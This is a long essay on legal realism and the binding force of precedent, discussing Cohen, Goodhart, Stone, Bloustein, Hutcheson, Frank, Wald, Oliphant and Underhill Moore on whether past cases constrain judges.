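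The form of the rules matters much more. Cohen's claim also allows rules that contain "or" and "unless". Ten facts can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and a complete rule of this kind assigns a winner to each one. The bicycle and mower decisions fix two of the winners. For each of the other 1,022 combinations, exactly half of the rules that fit both decisions favor the owner and half favor the keeper. Further decisions reduce the number of rules, but the split stays even for every combination that no court has decided. If all these rules were equally acceptable, a judge could learn nothing about a new case from the old ones. Precedents can guide her only if something other than logic limits the kinds of rule she may use.

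Samek points out that any description of a case depends on its purpose, so a judge does not start with a fixed list of facts. The same person may be described as an old lady, a widow or the mother of John Doe. Samek also denies that generalizations have a fixed order from narrow to broad. His example comes from *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the 1932 House of Lords decision about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. "Any noxious matter" sounds broader than "any dead snails", but to a snail dealer, a ban on snails, noxious or not, is broader.

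### Goodhart's material facts

Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, doubts that courts ever chose among these rules by taking the one that the earlier court stated, an approach he calls the classical theory. Judges often state a principle too broadly, and later courts have to narrow it. Lord Halsbury said in 1901 that the general expressions in a judgment must be read in light of the particular facts of the case. Some judgments state no principle. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the court said only that there must be judgment for the defendants, and lawyers have argued ever since about what the case stands for.

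Goodhart also rejected the classical theory, but he still believed that a single case could bind. In a 1930 article he proposed that the principle of a case consists of the facts that the judge who decided it treated as material and the decision based on those facts. If the judge gave no opinion, Goodhart would count every fact in the record as material unless it was plainly immaterial, which produces a very narrow principle.

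One of his examples was *Hambrook v. Stokes* (1925), which Lücke retells. A careless driver caused an accident that endangered a child. The child's mother saw it and died of shock, and her husband recovered damages. Goodhart asked whether a claim would also succeed if a bystander had died in the same way. He answered that it depended on how the judge treated the fact that the woman was the child's mother, writing that "it is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law." If the judge treated her being the mother as immaterial, the case protects bystanders too.

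The first judge marks each of the ten facts as material or immaterial, and so picks one of the 1,023 rules. The later judge has to accept his marks. This is a real answer to the argument as Stone put it in 1946, because the later judge no longer chooses the rule.

Stone replied in 1959 that the later judge still has to decide how generally to state each material fact. If it mattered that the woman in *Hambrook* was the child's mother, the rule might cover mothers, parents, close relatives or anyone looking after a child. Judges rarely say which description of a material fact they have in mind. Stone also argued that even if the level of generality were settled, the case would bind only a court whose facts were "on all fours" with the earlier ones, and that this reduced the binding part of a case "to vanishing point". In any other case, he said, the later court has to decide whether the facts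 the two cases share matter more than the facts that differ.

Stone's point about generality seems right, but he exaggerates when he says that almost nothing is left. If the *Hambrook* judge had clearly said that the woman's relationship to the child was irrelevant, a lower court could not refuse a bystander's claim just because she was not the mother. The first judge can mark a difference as immaterial and so remove it from dispute, but he cannot do this for a fact that he had no reason to consider, such as Quill's warning sign.

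Lücke tries to rescue Goodhart's theory by treating the material facts as the actual events of the case, not as classes of events. A later judge then compares the new events with the old ones by analogy instead of deducing a result from a rule. Lücke argues that this would disprove the view that the binding force of a precedent is an illusion. His account is probably closer to what judges do. But any two sets of events are alike in some ways and different in others, so the judge still has to decide which similarities count. Stone said judges could not avoid that choice.

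### Bloustein's reply

Edward Bloustein, a law professor at New York University, rejected the traditional theory for the same reasons as the realists, but he thought they had drawn the wrong conclusion from its failure because they confused a logical reason with a logically necessary one. One statement is a logically necessary reason for another if accepting the first and denying the second would be self-contradictory. *MacPherson* is not a logically necessary reason for any later decision, since one injured customer can win and the next can lose without contradiction. Bloustein doubted that any common-law lawyer had ever thought otherwise.

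But lawyers also call an argument a "logical reason" when a teacher would show it to students as a model of legal reasoning, and *MacPherson* is a perfect example. So the claim that the case can never be a logical reason for deciding another is trivially true in the first sense and false in the second. Bloustein compared this claim to being told that his desk was not a desk because it had no drawers.

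Cohen wrote that "to the cold eyes of logic" a difference in the parties' names is as large as the difference between care and negligence. In reply, Bloustein imagined that a week after *MacPherson*, someone called MacDougal is injured in exactly the same circumstances. He argued that every common-law lawyer would regard the first decision as completely convincing support for MacDougal's claim, and that none would think an argument about ethics or social policy necessary, or even relevant.

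Bloustein thought the realists made the same mistake as David Hume, who denied that anyone could have rational knowledge of matters of fact. It is logically possible that the sun will not rise tomorrow, because saying so involves no contradiction, but that is no reason to doubt that it will. Similarly, a rule limited to plaintiffs named MacPherson is logically possible but legally impossible, because settled law already makes the plaintiff's name irrelevant in a negligence suit. Bloustein thought this settled rule was as authoritative as a rule could be, and that other settled law excluded many of the rules listed by Oliphant, Radin and Stone.

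Bloustein did not think the remaining rule was always clear. When a statute is vague, or precedents conflict or do not fit the case, the judge has to use ethical, historical or other reasons. Even then, the language of the earlier opinion, the later decisions that applied it and other legal principles limit what she can make the precedent stand for. Bloustein admitted that he could not give precise criteria for what is legally possible.

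Bloustein compared three views of law to games. Traditional lawyers had imagined law as being like chess, which has a rule for every move and no doubt about how to apply it. The realists had replaced this picture with something like cowboys and Indians, in which children make up the rules as they play. Bloustein thought law was more like sandlot baseball, the informal game children play on empty lots. Some of its rules are clear and some are vague, and the players need a new one when somebody goes home to dinner and leaves only seventeen players on the field.

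Bloustein is right that underdetermination does not show that precedents fail to bind. The proof of Cohen's claim uses nothing specific to law, so if it discredited legal reasoning, it would discredit all reasoning from experience too. He is less fair when he calls the realists' point about logical necessity trivial. He begins his article by describing a traditional theory in which the judgment follows from the rule with certainty, although he doubts in a footnote whether the realists' opponents held it. If a judge writes as though the old cases left her no choice, it is a serious objection that another result would have been just as consistent with them.

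Bloustein's two main examples also differ in strength. Nobody would dispute MacDougal's claim, but *Hoenig v. Central Stamping*, in which a coffee urn's defective handle caused a caterer to scald himself, is less clear. Bloustein says that, for any lawyer who is not a metaphysician, *Hoenig* and *MacPherson* match almost exactly in the ways that matter legally. But Crane, an experienced judge on New York's highest court, dissented. The majority may have had the better argument, but because such a judge publicly defended the opposing reading, it was not legally impossible in the way that a rule about people named MacPherson is.

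### When the surrounding law is also made of precedents

The violin case can show how much Bloustein's reply achieves. Suppose settled law makes the owner's name and the day she was going to collect her property irrelevant. With two of the ten facts excluded, the number of possible rules falls from 1,023 to 255. If the kind of property is irrelevant too, it falls to 127. But 64 of these rules still require a yard, so a judge who wants to avoid *Moss v. Pell* can choose one of them and point out that the violin was in a workshop. The remaining rules all cover the violin only if settled law also makes the yard irrelevant.

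So greatly reducing the number of rules may not help the violinist at all. The repairer's lawyer needs only one difference between her case and the precedent that is still open to argument. MacDougal's case is easy because settled law has already dealt with every difference. In *Hoenig*, Crane could still argue about what kind of product the defendant had made.

Much of the law that settles such questions consists of precedents, and the argument from underdetermination applies to them too. Thousands of negligence cases fit both the rule that names are irrelevant and the rule that names are irrelevant unless the plaintiff is called MacDougal. Logic alone will never exclude the second rule, however many cases are added. Lawyers reject it because nobody can think of a reason why a person's name should affect a manufacturer's duty of care. This is a good enough ground, but it comes from a shared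 sense of what could count as a reason, which lawyers bring to the cases.

That shared sense fails when the law has already treated a difference as important, as New York law had treated the nature of the product for more than sixty years. Bartlett thought the older decisions ruled out Buick's liability. But those decisions were the precedents Cardozo was interpreting, so they could not independently restrict how he interpreted them.

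These questions can remain open long after a case is decided. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbor's mine, and the courts held the reservoir's owner liable without proof of fault. Leggatt says that lawyers have argued ever since about which activities the rule covers, whether the defendant must own the land and what kinds of injury count. He thinks this is normal, because no proposition of the common law has a single definitive wording. Lawyers who disagree about a statute requiring two witnesses for a will have fixed words to interpret, while those who disagree about *Rylands* are also arguing about what the rule is.

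Some precedents leave almost nothing open. D. P. Derham, whose 1963 article Samek discusses, pointed to decisions in which a high court answers a specific question. The House of Lords had held, for example, that the National Anti-Vivisection Society was not a charity for income tax purposes, and no lower court would reexamine that answer. Samek conceded that such a ruling is perfectly determinate, but he thought judges rarely have to apply one, since only a foolish or badly advised party would raise the question again. He was less impressed by Derham's broader claim that lower courts must give the same answer whenever the same issue comes back, because, he said, the next lawyer will take care to phrase the issue a little differently.

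Stone did not conclude that judges can do whatever they like. According to Aroney (2008), in *Julius Stone and the End of Sociological Jurisprudence*, he accepted that judges sometimes deduce a result from an existing rule. His claims about discretion were mainly about courts of final appeal, where he thought judges have "leeways of choice". Even there, they usually choose among alternatives that the legal materials give them, and they change the law in small steps. This more modest position fits the evidence from New York better than Cohen's infinity of rules does, because Cardozo and Bartlett disagreed without either considering a rule about people named MacPherson.

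## Do judges decide first and find precedents afterwards?

Cardozo and Bartlett both wrote as though the older cases had led them to their conclusions in MacPherson v. Buick. Their opinions don't show whether either judge had decided before reading those cases. Several realists thought that judges usually decided first and turned to precedents only to support their decision.

### A judge waits for his hunch

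Joseph Hutcheson had been a lawyer for eighteen years and a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven when he described how he decided cases. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) recalled hearing a learned judge announce, at the end of a difficult trial, that he would brood over the case and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson's teachers had taught him that judges sort facts into legal categories by pure reason, so as a very young lawyer he thought this was a poor joke, but by 1929 he thought the judge had told the truth.

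Hutcheson compared himself to Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who settles lawsuits by throwing dice, with large dice for plain cases and small ones for hard cases. He decided the plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In a hard case, he studied all the material, thought it over and waited for "that intuitive flash of understanding" that connects the question to a decision. Then he searched the legal categories for one that would support the result. He called the written opinion an "apologia" for a decision the judge has already made.

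This is weaker support for the realists than it first seems, because the hunch came only in hard cases and after a good deal of reading. In a patent case he described, he promised to read the briefs, legal authorities and record before waiting for his hunch. So he had seen the precedents before he decided, even if he went back to them afterwards for something to quote.

Hutcheson's examples are also mostly about questions that precedents could not have answered. When two ships collided, each crew swore the other was to blame, and he replayed the accident in his mind until he found a version that worked. In the patent case, he had to decide whether a device was a real invention or only a mechanical improvement, and he did not believe any objective test could settle that.

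Hutcheson was not entirely clear about what a judge should do when the law does not support the hunch. He thought a judge who could not find a category that at least appeared to fit would "feel uncomfortable", and might almost invent one but could never quite do so. Yet he also wrote that judges should decide difficult cases only when they have the hunch, whether or not they can give reasons other lawyers would accept.

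### Frank's attack on precedent

Hutcheson had limited his account to hard cases, but Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, quoted him at length and accepted the account as roughly true of how all judges think. Frank argued that people usually begin with a vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it, and he saw no reason to think that becoming a judge changes this.

His best example was a study of drunk drivers by a professor named Tulin. Courts in some states, such as Georgia, held that a drunk driver who recklessly ran someone over could be guilty of assault with intent to kill, while courts in others, such as Iowa, required an actual purpose to kill. Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was far lighter than Iowa's, so a Georgia court needed the more serious charge to impose a similar punishment. Tulin found that the drivers ended up with much the same sentences in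 both groups of states, even though the courts seemed to disagree about what intent means. This is better evidence than a judge's memory of his own thoughts, although it concerns how courts read statutes, not precedents.

Frank also quoted a letter by Chancellor Kent, a famous American judge of a century earlier. Kent wrote that he first mastered the facts, then saw where justice lay, and only then searched the authorities. A technical rule might hinder him "once in a while", but he almost always found principles that suited his view.

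In his chapter "Illusory Precedents", Frank argued that judges cannot really follow past decisions. A trial judge's decision, he wrote, comes from a unique experience. The judge watches the witnesses and may react to a cough, an accent or a beard without knowing it. After deciding, the judge writes an opinion applying a general rule to a tidy set of facts. To use the decision as a real precedent, a later judge would have to relive the experience and conclude that the first judge would have decided the new case the same way, which nobody can do from a published opinion. For the same reason, Frank rejected Oliphant's plan to study what courts had done with the facts. He later called himself a fact skeptic, meaning someone who thinks most lawsuits are unpredictable because nobody can foresee what the trial court will take the facts to be.

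Suppose the trial judge in *Moss v. Pell* had disbelieved Pell, the bicycle repairer, because he looked like a dishonest former tenant. The judge in Quill's case would never learn this, but she could obey the supreme court's rule that people who take charge of goods for pay must guard them with reasonable care. Frank gave good reasons to doubt that an opinion explains the decision it accompanies, but the opinion can still constrain the next judge.

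Frank also argued that the later judge controls what the earlier case means. She can take Llewellyn's strict view of it, or she can look behind the stated rule for the "true" ratio decidendi. Carleton Allen, a defender of precedent, had written that the later court must determine what that ratio was. Frank concluded that the earlier case "means only what the judge in the later case says it means."

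The claim that judges decide first and find precedents afterwards is close to true of a state's highest court, but less true of the judges below it. If the judge in Quill's case rules that *Moss v. Pell* applies only to bicycles, the losing side can appeal, and the judges who decided *Moss v. Pell* may reverse her decision.

Frank's remaining argument was that there were so many reported decisions that a court could usually find some to justify almost any conclusion. He was replying to a believer in precedent who had written proudly that a judge could nearly always find guidance somewhere in that huge mass. Frank offered no count to support his claim, but he did repeat advice he had received as a new lawyer from S. S. Gregory, a former president of the American Bar Association. Gregory told him to make the judge want to decide for his client and only then to cite precedents.

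A judge can also adjust the facts. Frank imagined two judges who would both decide for Jack in a lawsuit against Jill. Judge Mild describes the facts so that they fall under an old rule that favors Jack, while Judge Bold describes them so that they fall under an old rule that favors Jill, and then rejects that rule as unjust. John Dickinson, a legal scholar who defended the role of rules, conceded that courts "occasionally" evade a rule through their findings of fact. In *Are Judges Human?* (1931), Frank answered that nobody knew how often they did it, since judges do not report the difference between what they believed and what they wrote.

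### Self-deception

Frank wrote that judges who decide first and find precedents afterwards do so with "no insincerity or duplicity", because the average judge honestly believes that he is applying rules from earlier cases to objective facts. He suggested that conscious deception would be easier to cure, since judges who knew what they were doing could stop. In *Are Judges Human?*, he complained that law schools produce judges who pretend to think by rules and who, "worst of all", pretend this to themselves. Altman (1990), in *Beyond Candor*, separates candor from introspection because a judge can be entirely candid about her reasons and still not know what led her to the decision.

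If Frank was right, a judge's sincere statement that precedent left her no choice is weak evidence that it did. But the same doubt applies to Hutcheson and Kent, because judges who cannot observe their own thinking may be as wrong when they report hunches as when they report deductions. Frank also relied heavily on judges who said what he already believed.

He sounded more moderate in a preface to a later printing, written after several years as an appeals judge. He called it unthinkable to abandon precedent and said that able lawyers can usually predict how a court will treat the precedents when nobody disputes the facts. He said critics had misunderstood him, since he had been writing about trials in which witnesses contradict one another. In his hostile 1949 address *Law and the Liberal Mind*, McDermott treated this as a retreat and replied that everyone who has been near a courtroom knows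 that findings of fact are unpredictable.

McDermott had a point, since Frank's claims about the later judge's control and the supply of convenient cases have nothing to do with unreliable witnesses. But Frank had already admitted in 1930 that some cases are so simple that a judge must either apply a settled rule or openly overrule it, though he thought there were fewer such cases than most people assumed.

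### The New York magistrates

Frank's one set of statistics came from a survey of thousands of minor criminal cases in New York's City Magistrate's Court between 1914 and 1916. One magistrate heard 546 people charged with intoxication and discharged one of them. Another heard 673 and found 531, or 79%, not guilty. In disorderly conduct cases, one magistrate discharged 18% and another 54%, while for vagrancy the rate ranged from 4.5% to 79%. One magistrate fined 84% of the people he convicted and suspended sentence for 7%, while another fined 34% and suspended sentence for 59%. Everson, who reported the results, had hoped that magistrates would correct their peculiarities once they saw the figures, but the comparisons were so embarrassing that the court stopped producing them.

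The figures are strong evidence that the result depended on which magistrate a defendant got. Differences between the cases might explain some of the gaps. For example, the police in one district may have arrested only people who could barely stand. But that is unlikely to explain the difference between one discharge in 546 and nearly four in five.

The survey's figures are poor evidence about precedent. A magistrate hearing an intoxication charge had to decide whether the defendant had been drunk and how lenient to be, but seldom what an earlier case stood for. Two magistrates could both have followed every precedent on the subject and still produced these figures if one generally believed the police and the other did not. Testing whether precedent constrains judges would require comparing similar cases with and without a relevant precedent, which the survey did not do. The survey supports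 Frank's claims about fact-finding much better than his claims in "Illusory Precedents".

### Does it matter how the judge got there?

Many legal philosophers would accept most of Frank's account of how judges think but deny that it matters. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, traces this reply to Richard Wasserstrom, who in 1961 distinguished how a judge arrives at a decision (the process of discovery) from how she shows that the law supports it (the process of justification). If a judge thought of the answer while looking at a sunset, an opinion about the sunset would accurately describe her thinking but would not show whether the decision was legally correct. Wasserstrom therefore thought it was a mistake to criticize opinions for failing to describe how judges reach their results.

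Martin Golding compared judging to science. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing in front of his fire and watching the flames. Chemists judge the structure by the evidence, regardless of how he thought of it. Golding held that a judge's reasons can likewise be adequate even if a hunch or a bias came first.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a hunch discredits a decision, but it does less to show that precedents constrain judges. Experiments could have refuted Kekulé's idea no matter how much he liked it, whereas a judge tests her own hunch against cases that she helps to choose. If nearly every hunch passes, the test does not constrain her. Oldfather makes the related objection that when the legal materials would support either side, an adequate opinion can hide the real reason for the result. People who have to predict the court's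 next decision need to know that reason.

Oldfather also thinks that Wasserstrom and Golding define a decision too narrowly, as the choice of who wins. A court might reject a claim because the defendant was careful, or because the plaintiff was careless too. The defendant wins either way, but the ground matters to later defendants because later courts will use it. A judge often settles the ground while writing the opinion, so she has not finished deciding when she picks the winner. Even a judge who picks winners entirely by hunch may let precedents determine the grounds.

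### Where hunches come from

A hunch may also come from training in precedents. Hutcheson himself reported Radin's view that a result seems desirable to a judge partly because of the judge's training and experience. Frank agreed in a footnote that legal rules help judges form hunches as well as check them. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads a good lawyer to the right path. A judge who has read a hundred cases about lost property might feel at once that Pell should pay. She would have decided before looking anything up, but she might have decided differently if she had never read those cases.

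It is hard to know how often judges decide first and find precedents afterwards, because a judge cannot easily tell whether a hunch came from old cases or from her upbringing. Precedents can also influence judges who never mention them. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite past decisions as the basis for a judgment. In an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), Chinese judges typically read the precedents before the statutes and seemed to be influenced by the precedents, but rarely referred to them in their reasons.

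Training is at most part of the answer to Frank. It might explain why judges' feelings often agree with the precedents, but the way to test whether precedent constrains judges is to look at what they do when the two conflict.

### The opinion that won't write

Judges say "it won't write" when they cannot justify a result on paper. In section one's bicycle dispute, the judge who wanted Quill to win could not write an opinion she would sign. Frank allowed for this, writing that a person who cannot connect his conclusion to premises he accepts will give it up, "unless he is arbitrary or mad", and that a conscientious judge can use established rules to check a tentative result.

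The best testimony comes from Patricia Wald, who had sat on the federal appeals court in Washington since 1979. Wald (1995), in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*, said it was "not so unusual" for a judge to change the intended reasoning, or even the result, because the opinion could not be written as planned. Oldfather quotes other judges who say much the same. Judges have an interest in saying that the law restrains them, but Wald's article does not flatter them. She also described colleagues who bargained over the grounds of decisions and glossed over troublesome issues, and wrote that in virtually all cases the judge shapes her raw material.

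Her phrase "not so unusual" doesn't give a rate, and it covers changes of reasoning as well as changes of result. An opinion may also fail to write for reasons unrelated to precedent, such as a statute, a gap in the argument or something in the trial record. Counting judges who switch sides would not settle the matter either, because judges can switch for other reasons. *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching* describes Supreme Court cases in which no outcome had a majority until at least one justice changed his or her vote to create one.

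Even if the check works, it doesn't apply to many decisions. Wald reported that in the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts published no opinion in about 74% of the cases they decided on the merits. Law clerks wrote most of the short explanations given in these cases, usually within hours or days. She thought that explaining a preordained result in this way, with no concern for its effect on later cases, was quite different from writing a full opinion. Trial judges often give no written reasons.

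There is little experimental evidence on whether writing reasons changes results, and most of it is about bias. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave serving Chinese judges a case with material designed to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by this material than judges who decided immediately. But requiring judges to pause and think had a similar effect, so the writing itself may not have reduced the bias. When judges delegated the reasons to someone else, as many American judges do with their clerks, their biases grew stronger. In other experiments, Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges could use various legal techniques to justify biased results.

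Research outside law is mixed on whether putting thoughts into words helps. Oldfather describes experiments in which people who explained their thinking aloud did better at a puzzle that requires a series of logical steps, but worse at recognizing faces and at noticing deep similarities between stories. The last finding gives some reason to doubt that writing improves the use of precedent, since a judge comparing two cases also looks for similarities that matter. Oldfather suggests that the slower work of writing might avoid the problem, but he has no direct evidence that it does.

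None of these experiments shows a judge giving up a preferred result because of a contrary precedent. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that before their own experiments, nobody had tested whether having to give reasons makes judges less inclined to depart from a legal rule that seems unfair in the case before them. So it is reasonable to believe Wald that judges sometimes find they cannot justify their initial decision in a written opinion, but nobody knows how often a precedent is the reason.

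## Should one study facts and outcomes instead of stated rules?

If judges' opinions are a poor guide to what led them to their decisions, scholars might learn more by studying the decisions themselves. Oliphant proposed this in "A Return to Stare Decisis", an address he gave in 1927 as president of the Association of American Law Schools and published the next year.

### From what courts did to what they said

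Kikuchi (菊地, 2021), in *実践としてのリーガル・リアリズム* ("Legal Realism as Practice"), goes through Oliphant's address in detail. Oliphant said that stare decisis tells courts both to follow precedents rather than ignore them and to follow precedents rather than something else. Lawyers had argued for generations about whether following precedent was worth the loss of flexibility, but had paid little attention to what courts should follow. Oliphant compared choosing among a precedent's possible rules to choosing a seat in a huge empty stadium with the precedent at its center, and said that a judge must choose one.

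He thought that English procedure had once kept judges close to the disputes they decided. To sue in the king's courts, a plaintiff needed a writ, and each kind of writ fitted one kind of dispute. Kikuchi puts the number of kinds at about 60 in the middle of the thirteenth century, about 890 around 1320 and more than 2,500 in the fifteenth century. However broadly a judge stated a principle, it applied only to the kind of dispute that the writ covered. Life was also simpler and changed slowly, so judges understood the disputes they were settling.

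Industry and trade then produced disputes that the old forms did not fit. Courts stretched the forms to cover them, often by pretending the facts were different, and most American states eventually replaced all the forms with a single kind of lawsuit. After that, procedure no longer confined a broad statement to a narrow class of disputes. Publishers sold encyclopedias that strung together general remarks from opinions, and courts began to cite the encyclopedias. Oliphant said that stare decisis, standing by what earlier courts had decided, had given way to "stare dictis", standing by what those courts had said.

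This history is a little too neat, and the address cited no sources for it. Lon Fuller, a law professor at Duke, mocked it in *American Legal Realism* (1934) as the story of how foreign learning had debauched the "pristine pragmatism of our Anglo-Saxon fathers". He also complained that realists generally preferred case law to codes without investigating how either worked. But Oliphant could still be right about how to read cases even if he was wrong about medieval England.

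### Promises not to compete

Oliphant's best example was a set of cases about promises to stay out of a trade. Some courts had held these promises void and others valid, so the law looked contradictory. Oliphant ignored the opinions and asked who had made each promise. Kikuchi reports that every void promise came from an employee who had agreed not to compete with the employer after leaving the job. Every valid one came from someone who had sold a business and agreed not to compete with the buyer, apart from one case whose facts Oliphant could not discover. No opinion in either group suggested this distinction. Oliphant concluded that the judges had followed it by intuition and with surprising accuracy.

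The judges may have felt that someone who buys a bakery is paying partly for its customers, and will lose many of them if the seller opens another bakery across the street. They may also have felt that a baker's assistant who promises never to bake for anyone else might be giving up his living to get a job.

The example reverses Llewellyn's argument. A lawyer who knew the pattern could tell the assistant and the seller what to expect, while one who read only the opinions would think that a judge could choose either line of cases and rule as she liked. The results were more orderly than the stated reasons, so a skeptic who studies only those reasons may exaggerate how free judges are.

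One successful example does not show how often this happens. Oliphant may have picked it because it worked so well. Other groups of conflicting cases might still conflict however long a scholar studied their facts.

### The method in six steps

Put in order, the method looks like this:

1. Gather the cases on a question, including those that seem to conflict.
2. Set aside the reasons the judges gave.
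3. Record the facts of each case and who won.
4. Group the cases by type of situation, in ordinary terms such as "employee" and "seller of a business".
5. State the pattern that connects the situations with the results.
6. Use the pattern to predict cases that played no part in finding it.

Oliphant's example covers the first five steps. The sixth matters because anyone who looks at enough facts will find a pattern. Suppose a researcher studies ten cases and records a fact that is unrelated to the results and equally likely to be present or absent in each case. That fact has a 1 in 512 chance of perfectly separating the winning cases from the losing ones. If the researcher records 100 such facts, the chance that at least one separates the cases perfectly is about 18%. But an accidental pattern has only an even chance of predicting each new case, so it has a 1 in 32 chance of predicting five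 in a row.

Oliphant wanted a science based on observation, like astronomy or geology, since scholars cannot start lawsuits to see what happens. He thought rough measurements would often be good enough. In a study of New York labor disputes, he found that in about 60% of cases the plaintiff really sought only a temporary injunction, a court order that a judge could grant on written statements without hearing witnesses questioned. In those cases the order was in practice final, which nobody could have learned from the rule, since it described the order as temporary. A legislature deciding whether to change the procedure would need to know this, but not whether the exact figure was 60% or 60.4%.

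The method was also expensive. At Johns Hopkins, Oliphant and several colleagues conducted large surveys of court records. Llewellyn wrote in 1956 that a few intelligent newspaper reporters could have learned about as much in a tenth of the time or less, and at a tenth of the cost. Hessel Yntema, one of those colleagues, later recalled that their institute had to close when research money ran out in the 1930s.

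### Narrower categories

Llewellyn favored grouping cases by situation, and his 1931 essay "Some Realism about Realism" listed a belief in narrower categories among the views most realists shared. One rule about sales might have to cover both a farmer selling a horse to a neighbor and a merchant selling a shipload of wheat that neither party has seen. A judge who applies it to both will sometimes reach a result that suits the transaction and sometimes won't. Fuller quotes Llewellyn's explanation of why such cases are hard to predict: "Sometimes the facts win, sometimes the formula." If lawyers had separate rules for the horse and the wheat, the facts and the formula would conflict less often.

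Fuller, who criticized much else in realism, agreed that legal categories can make results less certain. He used to ask his students about two hunters in a swamp, unaware of each other. One shoots a duck, which falls into the other's arms. Students who had studied the cases on possession of wild animals split about evenly over who owned the duck. When Fuller asked them to imagine they had never read those cases, they all gave it to the hunter who shot it.

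This is only a classroom story. Real judges have read the cases on possession, which makes their decisions harder to predict from the facts alone. According to Fuller, lawyers who discuss a pending case usually argue about whether the judge will take a "technical" view or give way to other considerations. To have that argument, they need to know the doctrine as well as the facts.

Narrower categories can also be wrong. In 1938 Llewellyn admitted that some of what he had written about warranty cases eight years earlier needed correction. He had written it "with some blithe assurance of printing truth".

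### Underhill Moore's bankers

Underhill Moore (1879–1949), who taught at Columbia and then Yale, carried the study of behavior further than any other realist. *The Lawyer's Law*, by Moore and Sussmann, described much of a lawyer's work as advising clients how other people are likely to behave. Judges are among those people, and Moore wanted to know what their decisions depended on. In Fuller's account, Moore thought that rules had no real control over judges and that nobody could study judges' philosophies scientifically. He therefore looked to the habits of the community, and expected judges to favor or oppose a litigant according to how closely the litigant's conduct had followed common practice.

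Moore tested this on three cases about banks that charged a customer's overdue note, a written promise to repay a loan, to the customer's checking account. Courts in New York and Pennsylvania had decided one way, and a South Carolina court had decided the other. Moore's investigators watched tellers at work and asked experienced bankers what they would do in different situations. They found that the conduct in all three cases departed from ordinary banking practice. Moore then compared how far each case departed from the nearest ordinary practice, and the differences seemed to explain why the South Carolina court had disagreed with the other two. He concluded that the study "probably justifies the inference of a causal relation" between common practice and court decisions.

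The evidence for that conclusion was thin. Fuller pointed out that the South Carolina judges had divided equally, so Moore had explained only two of the four votes. Fuller also had a rival explanation. Having lived in the South, he believed people there treated a debt as a personal relationship with duties on both sides, so a Southern judge might resent a banker who ignored an overdue note for a long time and then suddenly began refusing the customer's checks. This was a guess, but Moore could not show from three cases that his own explanation was better.

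Fuller's more general objection was that Moore recorded what bankers did without asking why. A banker might wait before charging an overdue note because the customer is rich or has obviously forgotten. Moore had anticipated this objection, replying that his bankers answered his questions with "positive assurance". Fuller thought they were confident because the questions left out everything that would have made them hesitate. He suspected that a hundred lawyers would be just as confident if asked whether a man who has rescinded a contract can sue on it, but much less confident if they saw actual cases.

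Moore had hoped to avoid judgments about purpose and fairness, but he needed them to measure how far each case departed from ordinary practice. He asked whether the parties' conduct was as efficient as the usual method and whether people would resent it as unfair. Fuller observed that this amounted to asking whether the conduct was reasonable, as judges already did.

It is also unclear how the judges could have been responding to banking practice. Moore's investigators took months to learn it, and published biographies of the South Carolina judges mention no experience in banking. Moore answered that the surrounding culture shapes a judge's ideas, at least through what the judge hears people say. Fuller could not see how this would teach anyone how bank tellers work. A teller's habits may even come from a half-remembered idea of the law, in which case a judge who followed them would be relying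 on the teller's understanding of the law.

Fuller saw some value in the investigation. Courts often assume they know how a trade works, and he credited Moore with showing that someone should check this assumption.

### Parked cars

Moore later chose a subject with many more observations. In *Law and learning theory*, Moore and Callahan (1943) studied how people parked on city streets. They chose parking because it was familiar, not because it interested them. They compared drivers' behavior with and without ordinances, signs and other measures meant to control it, and explained the differences with a theory of learning from experimental psychology. The behavior varied regularly enough for them to describe it with an equation.

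Yntema (1944), in *"Law and Learning Theory" Through the Looking Glass of Legal Theory*, admired the study's care. He thought it showed that scholars could measure how legal regulation affects conduct without worrying about free will. But he wanted the study repeated in other places, just as an anatomist who has dissected one heart should dissect more before deciding what a normal heart looks like.

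The parking study provides almost no evidence about precedent, because it measured how parking rules changed drivers' behavior, not how past cases affect judges. If anything, it supports the idea that stated rules affect behavior, although Moore had begun by dismissing rules as a way to explain what judges do.

Yntema also saw why a researcher with Moore's standards would study parking. Statistics require many similar events that a few factors can describe. Parking happens all day, but people usually go to court over something unusual and complicated. Yntema therefore thought that a close reading of individual disputes was often a better way to study litigation. When he was a young teacher at Columbia, he had published a long history of a medieval law of murder, and Moore had told him it was a pity to spend so much effort on such a subject. Yntema now asked whether Moore had chosen the important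 question about parking.

### Frank's objection

Frank rejected Oliphant's plan because published opinions leave out much of what influenced the judge. For example, a table of facts and outcomes would not show that Pell looked like a dishonest former tenant.

A follower of Oliphant can reply that the method needs only facts that regularly accompany results, not an account of the judge's thoughts. Whether someone sold a bakery or merely worked there seldom depends on which witness the judge believes. One judge may distrust men with beards and another may trust them, but over many cases such reactions will tend to blur a pattern rather than create a false one. If they matter too much, the pattern will fail when someone tests it on new cases.

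This reply works better for appeals than for trials. Appeal judges mostly work from a written record, so they, like the researcher, do not see what a witness looks like. In a trial that depends on whether the defendant was drunk, a table of recorded facts may predict very little. The New York magistrates' figures suggest that knowing which magistrate heard the case would predict the outcome better.

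A harder problem is that researchers usually get the facts from the judge's opinion, so they cannot set it aside completely. If the judge described the facts to suit the result, as Frank's Judge Mild did, the result will seem to follow from them. Researchers can avoid this by reading the contracts, pleadings and trial transcripts, but these no longer exist for many old cases.

### Which facts go in the table?

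Researchers cannot record everything about a case, so they must choose which facts to record, much as judges must decide which similarities between cases count. A researcher who noted the trade, the town and the length of each promise not to compete, but not whether the promisor had sold a business, would have missed Oliphant's pattern. Oliphant checked for a sale because he already had some idea of why it might matter.

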